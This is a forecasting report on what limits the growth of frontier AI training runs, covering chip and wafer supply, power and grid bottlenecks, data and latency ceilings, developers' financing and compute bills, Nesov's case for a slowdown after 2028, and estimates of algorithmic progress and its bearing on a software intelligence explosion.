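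The 2024 study assumed that new chips would get 44 per cent faster each year, so the current 2.5× annual growth in new computing capacity requires about 74 per cent more chips each year. It also put growth in advanced wafer production at 5 to 20 per cent a year. If AI chips use 74 per cent more wafers each year while production grows 15 per cent, AI's share of production rises by half every year and reaches 100 per cent around 2030. After that, making more AI chips requires more factories. If wafer production grows 5 to 20 per cent a year and chips get 44 per cent faster, new computing capacity grows only 1.5× to 1.7× a year. The study estimated that wafer growth could reach 27 per cent if TSMC raised its investment sharply, which would increase capacity growth to 1.8×. Even these figures may be too high, because part of the gain in speed comes from putting more silicon in each chip.

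The supply of computing capacity is currently growing 2.5× a year, within the study's expected range of 1.9× to 2.9×. That range assumes 30 to 100 per cent more chips each year and includes the gains from faster chips. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

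### Power, grids and construction

A third identity links the electricity a run draws to its compute:

power growth = compute growth ÷ (energy-efficiency growth × duration growth)

With training compute growing 4.5× a year, energy efficiency 1.4× and run duration 1.15×, power demand grows 2.8× a year. Epoch AI and the power institute forecast growth of 2.2× to 2.9× a year, which would have the largest runs drawing 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The 2024 study estimated 6 gigawatts for its run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

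Individual sites have kept pace so far. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3× a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year). The ratio of the two rates implies that computing capacity per watt grows about 1.4× a year. If the power trend continues from just over one gigawatt in November 2026, the largest site will draw 6 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 100 gigawatts in mid-2032. Announced plans make 6 gigawatts plausible, but 100 gigawatts would be a fifth of average US electricity generation in 2023. Growth in site size is already uneven, with nothing much larger than Colossus 2 due until the second half of 2027.

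Construction time limits how fast developers can react. A gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build, and in that time a record growing 3.3× a year rises twelvefold. A company that wants its site to hold the record when it opens must start building one twelve times the size of today's largest, before it knows whether the next generation of models will justify it.

Connecting a site to the grid can take longer than building it. In the 2024 study, new US power plants waited an average of five years to be connected, while transformers took up to two years and transmission lines about ten. Slides from the International Energy Agency (IEA), *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), plot bottlenecks in turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and packaging on a timeline that extends to six years. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues,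 according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though many are power plants and batteries.

Some US developers are bypassing the queue with on-site gas turbines. Satellite tracking in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* shows that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Reliable supply requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in a year. The IEA thinks on-site gas might provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

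### Chip trends against power forecasts

The IEA expects the electricity used by all data centres to roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Its November 2026 outlook puts the 2030 figure at about 1,000, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is an average of 114 gigawatts, which is very hard to reconcile with the growth in chip sales.

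OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents needed about 22 gigawatts. The table below compares four ways of estimating a world total for 2030, assuming that energy efficiency keeps improving 1.4× a year. These estimates are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts.

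| Basis | H100-equivalents in 2030 | Growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity keeps growing 2.5× a year | 2.2 billion | 2.6× |
| Analysts' forecast of chip shipments | About 0.9 billion, by mid-2031 | 2.0× |
| 100 GW of AI data centres | 0.5 billion | 1.9× |
| AI data centres' electricity use triples | 0.3 billion | 1.7× |

The second row starts from the forecast in Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) that buyers will receive over 130 million AI processors in the next five years. The row's other assumptions are that the average chip starts at 2.5 H100-equivalents and becomes 44 per cent faster each year. Epoch AI considers the third row's total of 100 gigawatts plausible, and the IEA projects the tripling in the last row.

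The chips in the first row would need about 440 gigawatts, nearly the average output of all US power stations combined in 2023. Either growth in chip sales slows well before 2030 or the power forecasts are much too low. The IEA's forecast looks cautious, since it has electricity use at AI-focused data centres tripling in five years, which requires growth of only 25 per cent a year, and that use grew 50 per cent in 2025. But the forecast would have to be several times too low for there to be enough power for the chips in the first row. Growth of around 2× a year in the world's AI computing power to 2030 seems a better central assumption than 2.5×, with most of the slowdown coming late in the decade.

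The 2024 study's result still holds. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents for about five months, or around 6 per cent of the world total even in the last row.

### Data and latency

The amount of text a run needs grows more slowly than its compute. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, this becomes:

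training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

A hundredfold larger run therefore needs only ten times as much data. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text and would hold 50 per cent more by 2030, so text alone would almost be enough. Images and video could supply several hundred trillion more. But a run of 10^31 FLOP needs about 6 quadrillion tokens, and the naive 2035 run of 2 × 10^32 FLOP needs 26 quadrillion, which is more than the study's highest estimate of the data available.

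Data that models generate themselves could fill the gap. The study's speculative estimate is that creating enough of it would about double a run's compute. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Google DeepMind went much further with AlphaGo Zero, using about 100 times as much compute to simulate games as to train the model. The stock of human writing also matters less than it seemed to in 2024, because reinforcement learning plays a growing role. It seems better to treat data as an added expense than as a limit on training.

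Latency is a firmer limit, though a distant one. A model processes its training data in batches, and each batch must pass through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Adding chips doesn't remove the delay at each layer, which the study put at a minimum of about 110 microseconds. A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens in batches of 60 million, would need to process 233 million batches one after another. To finish in nine months, it could spend only a tenth of a second on each batch, which leaves time for fewer than 1,000 layers.

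Communication between servers adds further delay, but larger models may be able to use larger batches. The study put the ceiling between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, on the speculative assumption that batch size grows roughly as the cube root of model size. Growth of 5× a year from 10^26 would reach the lower figure in 2033 and the upper one in 2035. Even with an unlimited budget, developers couldn't keep that trend going through the 2030s without changing how chips are connected or how models are trained.

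### Running out of share to gain

Even when total supply is the constraint, one developer can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4× a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Such a gap can last only for a time that is easy to calculate:

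years left = log (maximum share ÷ current share) ÷ log (developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The table below starts from 25 per cent at the end of 2025 and assumes that the three companies could never hold more than 80 per cent.

| Three developers' growth | World growth | Years until the limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 4.0 | Early 2030 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.5 | Mid-2028 |
| 4× | 2× | 1.7 | Autumn 2027 |
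| 3× | 2.5× | 6.4 | Spring 2032 |

Starting from 20 or 30 per cent moves the second date by less than half a year. The 80 per cent maximum is more doubtful and probably too high, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and have their own frontier models to train and advertising and recommendation systems to run. A lower maximum would make every date earlier.

A final run can also take a larger share of its developer's compute. Suppose OpenAI's share of world compute rose from about 12.5 to 40 per cent, and the share of its R&D compute used for final runs rose from a tenth to half, all of it in one run. The run would then be 16 times larger. If the run's compute grew 5× a year while world supply grew 2.5×, this 16-fold increase would be used up in four years, or in three if supply grew only 2×. The increase already includes the effect of longer runs, because a longer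 run takes a larger share of the year's compute.

Developers may never use all of that room. Anthropic and OpenAI also need compute to serve customers, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Once a developer's share of the world's compute stops rising, its own compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4× a year after that would require more than doubling the world's spending on AI infrastructure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

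### Which limits ease in the 2030s

More spending can increase the supply of packaging, memory and power within a few years. Intel is offering alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. The 2024 study projected that by 2030 power infrastructure would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips it supplies, which is expensive but not prohibitive. The IEA thinks regulatory reform and better use of existing lines could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of the projects now in grid queues. It also thinks data centre demand could be higher than projected after 2030, once current investment in equipment and chip factories takes effect.

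Transmission lines and chip factories take longer to build. A transmission line that takes ten years must be started by 2027 to help power a training run in 2037. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027. Data centres can grow much faster than that while they use about 3 per cent of the world's electricity, but not if they come to use 20 or 30 per cent.

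More money can't raise the share limit, because no group can use more than all of the world's compute. Training runs would get longer only if chips and methods improved more slowly, which would also remove much of the reason for training a new model. Network designers can shorten the delays inside a data centre, but signals between distant sites can't travel faster than light in glass. Synchronising one batch around an 11,000-kilometre loop of US data centres takes at least 110 milliseconds. That delay alone would cap a 300-day run at about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, by the study's estimate.

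The wafer calculation gave supply growth of 1.5× to 1.8× a year for the 2030s. Once training runs can grow only as fast as supply, dividing that growth by 1.49 gives cost growth of 1 to 23 per cent a year, far slower than 2.4× or 3.5×. The date of the slowdown then matters more than the exact rate afterwards. For example, if the cost of the $140 million run grows 2.4× a year until the end of 2030 and 1.2× a year from then on, it reaches about $12 billion by the end of 2035. Without the slowdown, it would reach $370 billion. If the slowdown comes two years later, the figure is $46 billion.

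## Checking whether the money will be there

Epoch AI's 2024 study of chips, power and data left open whether anyone would pay for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Developers have to secure computing capacity years before they know what the resulting models will earn, so funding for such a run depends on how much investors and lenders will provide on the basis of expected revenue.

### Who pays for the computing

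Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing. They pay for it out of revenue and, when that isn't enough, by selling shares to investors. Anthropic now comes close to covering its costs with revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $16.8 billion and made an adjusted profit (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). In November it raised another $81.3 billion in a record share offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

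OpenAI depends more on investors. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion that quarter and was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

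Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, own most of the data centres and have other businesses to draw on. They used to cover their capital expenditure with operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, but that is ending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that their capital expenditure has grown about 70 per cent a year since 2023 and their operating cash flow only 23 per cent, so that spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for a year after that, spending would exceed cash flow by 38 per cent (1.70 ÷ 1.23).

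Epoch AI's trend lines showed free cash flow turning negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta later that year, but it was already negative at both companies by late October 2026. All five companies are still profitable because accountants deduct the cost of a data centre from profits gradually over its useful life.

The hyperscalers make up the difference by selling shares and bonds. Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be over twice the 2025 total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

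Companies also sign long leases and purchase commitments, which let someone else borrow the money to build. In October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by the five companies, including leases of up to 30 years. The Bank of England's total, slightly over $4 trillion, covers debt already issued as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

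The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. It also said AI investment might be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make every later data centre more expensive to finance.

Adding these sums together would count much of the same computing twice, because a developer's rent repays the cloud company's capital expenditure.

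### A compute bill that triples every year

Anthropic's compute bill is running at about $40 billion a year. It has been growing 4× a year, and OpenAI's 3×. The table compares a $40 billion bill growing at 3× and 2× a year with the consensus forecast Vanguard gives for all hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

| Year | Bill growing 3× a year | Bill growing 2× a year | Hyperscaler capital expenditure |
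|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $777 billion |
| 2027 | $120 billion | $80 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $360 billion | $160 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | $320 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.2 trillion | $640 billion | $1.2 trillion |

If one company's bill triples every year, it would pass $3 trillion in 2030, nearly 3 per cent of current annual world output. By 2033 it would be $87 trillion, about three quarters of current output. The $81.3 billion from Anthropic's share offering would cover eight months of the 2027 bill and nine days of the 2030 one.

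Building the data centres would cost even more than the bill itself. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a gigawatt at $38 billion. With operating expenses, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year over a five-year life. If owners charged only that, a $3.2 trillion bill would cover the rent on about 380 gigawatts, which would cost over $14 trillion to build. If they charged twice as much, construction would still cost about $7 trillion. By comparison, analysts expect hyperscalers to spend a total of $4.6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, for all customers and uses.

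The analysts' forecasts may well be too low. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), so the January forecast was a third too low even though the year had already started. The forecast may be flat from 2027 onwards because few analysts model those years in detail. But if the 2030 forecast is also a third too low, correcting it would raise it only to $1.8 trillion.

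### What revenue could support

Revenue has grown fast enough that a tripling bill looks affordable for a while. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion by August 2026. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

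Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of 2.4× a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI grew at about the same pace between late August and the end of November, when it reached $50 billion. But Landymore reports that it hardly grew in the last two of those months and ended 20 per cent below plan. Three months is a short period, and a successful new model could reverse the slowdown. Still, revenue has recently grown more slowly than compute spending, which is why compute took a larger share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter than in the second.

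The next table extends Anthropic's October run rate by four years, assuming the company spends 60 per cent of revenue on compute, about the same share as in the third quarter, and raises no outside money.

| Revenue growth per year | Revenue in late 2030 | Affordable compute bill | Implied growth of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | $410 billion | $250 billion | 1.6× |
| 2× | $1.3 trillion | $780 billion | 2.1× |
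| 2.4× | $2.7 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 2.5× |
| 3× | $6.6 trillion | $3.9 trillion | 3.1× |

Only the last row supports a $3.2 trillion bill, and it requires one company's revenue to reach nearly 6 per cent of current world output.

Anthropic's shareholders don't seem to expect that. PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Scaled in proportion to the $1.5 trillion offer price, that becomes $540 billion to $700 billion, which would mean growth of 1.6× to 1.7× a year and support a compute bill of $320 billion to $420 billion. The scaling is crude, since a higher price can also reflect higher margins or more growth after 2030. OpenAI was planning for similar growth in the spring, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it projected compute spending of $121 billion by 2028. That is an increase of about 1.6×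 a year from $50 billion in 2026, though OpenAI has since raised its overall compute plans.

Signed contracts give a lower bound on spending. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. A bill growing 3× a year would come to about $83 billion over the same period, so existing contracts cover most of a tripling for 2027. The remaining commitments, which run to the end of 2030, average about $117 billion a year. That is too little to cover continued tripling, though Anthropic will surely sign more contracts.

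A reasonable central assumption is that the largest developers' compute bills grow 1.7× to 2× a year until 2030. A $40 billion bill would then grow to between $330 billion and $640 billion.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong commentator whose model estimates appear above, argued in 2025 that funding limits would stop training compute from growing at its recent pace by about 2029. He was considering the capital cost of the largest training system, not the cost of a training run on it.

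1. The systems behind the leading models of 2024 had about 100,000 H100 chips and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, for $22 billion to $28 billion. The cost therefore rises about 2.35× a year, or between five- and sixfold every two years.
2. At that pace, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was borderline plausible, but that nobody would find $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.
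3. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance. Nesov put that at 1.4× a year, against 3.55× a year for the largest systems from 2022 to 2026.
4. On a logarithmic scale, growth is then log 3.55 ÷ log 1.4, or about 3.8 times, slower. The largest systems would become 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

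With Epoch AI's newer price-performance figure of 1.49× a year, growth would be 3.2 times slower and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years.

The cost trend has held up, since the largest site of November 2026 would cost about $46 billion, more than Nesov expected. But the link between the largest site and the largest training run has weakened, because sites such as Colossus 2 could already train much larger models than developers have chosen to. Even if the largest site stopped growing now, the largest run could keep growing 5× a year for one to two years by using more of that site.

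Nesov's assumption about funding has held up less well. He reasoned from the existing technology giants that a mildly useful product for everyone in the world earns its maker about $100 billion a year. Anthropic had nearly reached that by October 2026 and was still growing. Building a $770 billion system over two years would be a very large bet, but it no longer looks impossible, since it would take about a third of the capital expenditure that analysts expect from hyperscalers in 2029 and 2030.

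A higher spending ceiling would not delay the slowdown much, however. The system after that, in 2032, would cost $4.2 trillion. If Nesov underestimated the available money by a factor of 5.5, the slowdown would come two years later than he expected.

It is less clear whether compute growth would then fall all the way to the rate at which price-performance improves. Chip companies earn large margins, and if their customers stopped increasing their budgets, competition would probably cut prices. Nesov replied that removing those margins could reduce a system's cost by at most about 60 per cent, and only once, which is equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4× a year. Budgets could also keep rising slowly as AI spreads through the economy. If they grew 10 per cent a year, compute would grow about 1.55× a year, and Nesov accepted that this might bring the second 2,000-fold increase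 forward to 2045. Growth might instead fall further, because chip sales pay for the research that makes chips better. If sales levelled off, price-performance could improve more slowly than it does now.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Financing hasn't been the obstacle so far, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains why. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged.

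About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

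The interest rates give some idea of what that promise is worth. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the main $24 billion portion, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support and that the borrower repays last. On $24 billion, the 2.75-point difference would come to $660 million a year, but Broadcom's support saves less than that because the order of repayment explains part of the difference. Lenders therefore took some direct risk on Anthropic, though at a higher rate and for a small share of the total.

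The other $15.2 billion or so pays for five data centres with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. This fits the Bank of England's description of "circular" financing, because Google is partly guaranteeing the rent on buildings that will hold its own chips.

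Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Broadcom and the lenders Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion. Spread over two years, that is about $380 billion a year, or about a tenth of the value of bonds that companies with good credit ratings now issue worldwide each year, which seems feasible.

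The case study is weaker evidence about the 2030s. It shows that lenders will advance $50 billion to a company whose revenue is multiplying when two much richer companies share the risk. A disappointing year for AI would hurt Anthropic, the resale value of the chips and the guarantors' own AI businesses at the same time, so the guarantees would lose value just when lenders most needed them. The guarantees also depend on a few large companies whose balance sheets can't grow 3× a year.

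### What each forecast needs in the 2030s

Nesov and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because the case study covers the years to 2028 and Nesov's slowdown begins later. Continued 4× growth would eventually require the world to more than double its AI capital expenditure every year, and that spending is already approaching 1 per cent of world output. Even Epoch AI thinks the world could keep this up only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

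Nesov is right only if AI revenue growth slows as it has for other technology companies. In You and Bye's description of that path, growth falls from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50 per cent and eventually to the 20 or 30 per cent of today's technology giants. They still expect that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion in 2027 and models then stopped improving, wider adoption alone would eventually make AI a trillion-dollar industry. If 60 per cent of that revenue went to compute, all developers together would have $600 billion a year to spend on it, and that total would grow slowly.

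For spending to keep growing at its recent pace, each new generation of models has to open up new markets as large as the last one did, as coding agents did in 2026. Lenders would also have to accept AI companies' own promises to pay, without a richer guarantor. Even then, growth has to slow at some point in the decade. If spending were $640 billion in 2030 and only doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2035, more than a sixth of current world output. In a similar calculation, You and Bye find that revenue would match the size of the world economy in about six years if it tripled every year. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but it implies that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

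The main disagreement is therefore over whether the slowdown starts around 2029 or a few years later, and whether spending then levels off or falls.

### If investment falls

A fall could start with a modest disappointment, because developers' costs are much more fixed than their revenue. Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if it goes unused, while many of its customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. The company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is about 15 cents for every dollar of commitments due in the year from October. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so it can still pay if demand falls short.

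If demand fell short, some capacity would stand idle and rents would drop, possibly by a lot. Operating expenses are only about a tenth of a site's yearly cost, so its owner loses less by renting it out at a fifth of the full cost than by switching it off. Lower rents would also reduce the dollar cost of training, so a fall in that cost would not necessarily mean that training runs were getting smaller.

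Developers that rely on outside investors would be the first to stop building frontier models. Google and Meta could keep going on their advertising profits, but a company whose losses exceed its revenue could not continue for long. Nesov expects a slowdown around 2030 to bankrupt many AI developers and cloud companies, with spending later recovering from a lower level. He compares it with the telecoms bubble of 2000, when the largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford to spend only three to four times that amount in a year. The survivors of an AI slump could rent or buy the failed companies' chips cheaply, so the largest training runs might keep growing even as fewer companies could attempt them.

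The world's stock of computing would also keep growing. Suppose it has been doubling every year and chips last five years. If investment then halves and stays there, buyers still get about three quarters as much new computing in the first year as in the year before, and the amount rises each year after that, because price-performance keeps improving. The stock grows about 1.35× in the first year and nearly 1.4× a year after that.

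The two-year construction time adds a further delay, because owners will usually finish sites they have mostly paid for. If investment peaked in 2029, record-setting sites could still open in 2031, and the most expensive training run could come even later. A forecaster who saw capital expenditure fall in 2030 should expect fewer developers and lower rents within months, but training runs might not shrink for two years or more.

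## Adjusting for better algorithms and automated research

Chips and budgets limit how much computation developers can buy, but the capability they get from it also depends on their methods. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training recipes and data, so the same result takes less computation every year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If it improves 3× a year, a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^25 now. Forecasters often combine it with compute in one quantity:

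effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer can therefore double its effective compute by buying twice as many chip-hours or by finding a method that needs half as many.

### Cheaper copies, dearer frontier

Better algorithms make every existing level of capability cheaper to reproduce, and cheaper chips add to the saving:

cost after n years = cost today ÷ (algorithmic gain × price-performance gain)^n

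The table applies this to the $140 million run of 10^26 FLOP, with chips improving 1.49× a year and algorithms improving 3× or 6×.

| End of year | Compute needed at 3× | Cost at 3× | Compute needed at 6× | Cost at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $31 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7 million | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.8 million |
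| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $350,000 | 7.7 × 10^22 | $22,000 |
| 2035 | 5 × 10^21 | $200 | 10^19 | 40 cents |

The last row is not credible. One H100 performs 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of that size would use about 6 billion tokens, compared with 18 trillion for the original model, which is very unlikely to be enough to reproduce the original's knowledge. These rates can hold for a few years after a capability first appears, but not indefinitely.

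The best model of each year doesn't get cheaper in the same way. A developer that keeps its budget at $140 million gets 4.5 times as much effective compute a year later if algorithms improve 3×, and 8.9 times as much if they improve 6×. Since each dollar buys more, a larger budget can become more attractive, provided customers will pay for the extra capability. Competition also encourages larger budgets. If a rival can match today's $140 million model for $16 million to $31 million by the end of 2027, the original developer has to train a better model to keep its lead.

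Subtracting algorithmic progress from the cost trend would count its effect twice. Frontier training costs grew 2.4× to 3.5× a year while algorithms were improving, so the trend already includes whatever effect those improvements had on budgets.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, algorithms account for only 41 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve 6×, they account for 53 per cent. His statement fits better with the 6× estimate, or with a company whose training compute has grown more slowly than the industry trend. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Better algorithms may shift spending from final training runs to experiments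 without reducing the total.

### Why estimates run from 3× to 60×

The usual estimate of past algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval from roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

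Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar figure using time horizons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They estimated how much horizons lengthen with training compute alone, then attributed the remaining growth to algorithms. This gave a rate of algorithmic progress of 3.5× a year, but with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9× to 37×. They estimated the effect of compute from only two families of models, so the close match only weakly confirms the older figure.

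Ho and other colleagues put the rate at about 6× in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale. Benchmark scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning and from data aimed at useful tasks, and a test of text prediction misses much of these gains. An estimate based on benchmarks should therefore be higher even if both studies are right. The newer study also covers more recent models.

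Unlike the others, the highest estimates measure how quickly compute requirements fall for a capability that some frontier model has already reached. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives estimates from 16× to 60× a year.

One objection is that the first model to reach a level may have been unusually wasteful. Suppose it used 10^26 FLOP when the best methods of the day needed only 2 × 10^25, and a year later another developer matches it with 3 × 10^24. The measured gain is 33×, but methods improved by less than 7×. Later developers that train on a stronger model's outputs also look more efficient than they are.

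| Estimate per year | Compute needed halves every | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 8 months | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | Time horizons |
| 6× | 4.6 months | Combined benchmarks |
| 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months | Catching up with an earlier frontier |

For the frontier, 3× to 6× seems the right range in 2026. The catch-up figures are more useful for forecasting when a smaller company could afford last year's best capability.

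### Gains that need scale

All of these rates are calculated as if an algorithm saved the same fraction of compute at any size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the fraction often changes with size. They started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale experiments, they removed important innovations to measure what each had contributed. Together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and a survey of other innovations added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

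Experiments at several scales explained much of the difference. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's performance improved faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew from modest in small models to enormous in large ones. At the scale of recent models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

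Part of the apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from larger training runs. If growth in training compute slows in the 2030s, measured algorithmic progress should slow too, even if researchers have as many good ideas as before. People who train small models will also have gained much less than 3× a year from better algorithms.

The finding matters for automated research because of a possible feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, the better systems do faster research, and capability accelerates without more chips. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, summarises the condition in one ratio:

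r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Progress reinforces itself if r, the return on software research, is above 1, and gradually dies out if r is below 1. Suppose a new design saves 1.1× compute at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25. Researchers who credit it with 4× overstate r, because compute would stay roughly fixed during a software explosion and the design would never reach the scale where it saves that much.

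Davidson accepts the direction of this argument but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure progress over months rather than decades. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain is 2.5×.

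These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest correction can matter. Because r compares growth rates, the correction changes log 3.3 to log 2.5, a reduction of about a quarter. A company that had estimated r at 1.2 would have to lower it to 0.9, which is below the threshold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish both measurements, because outsiders can't tell how large the correction is without them.

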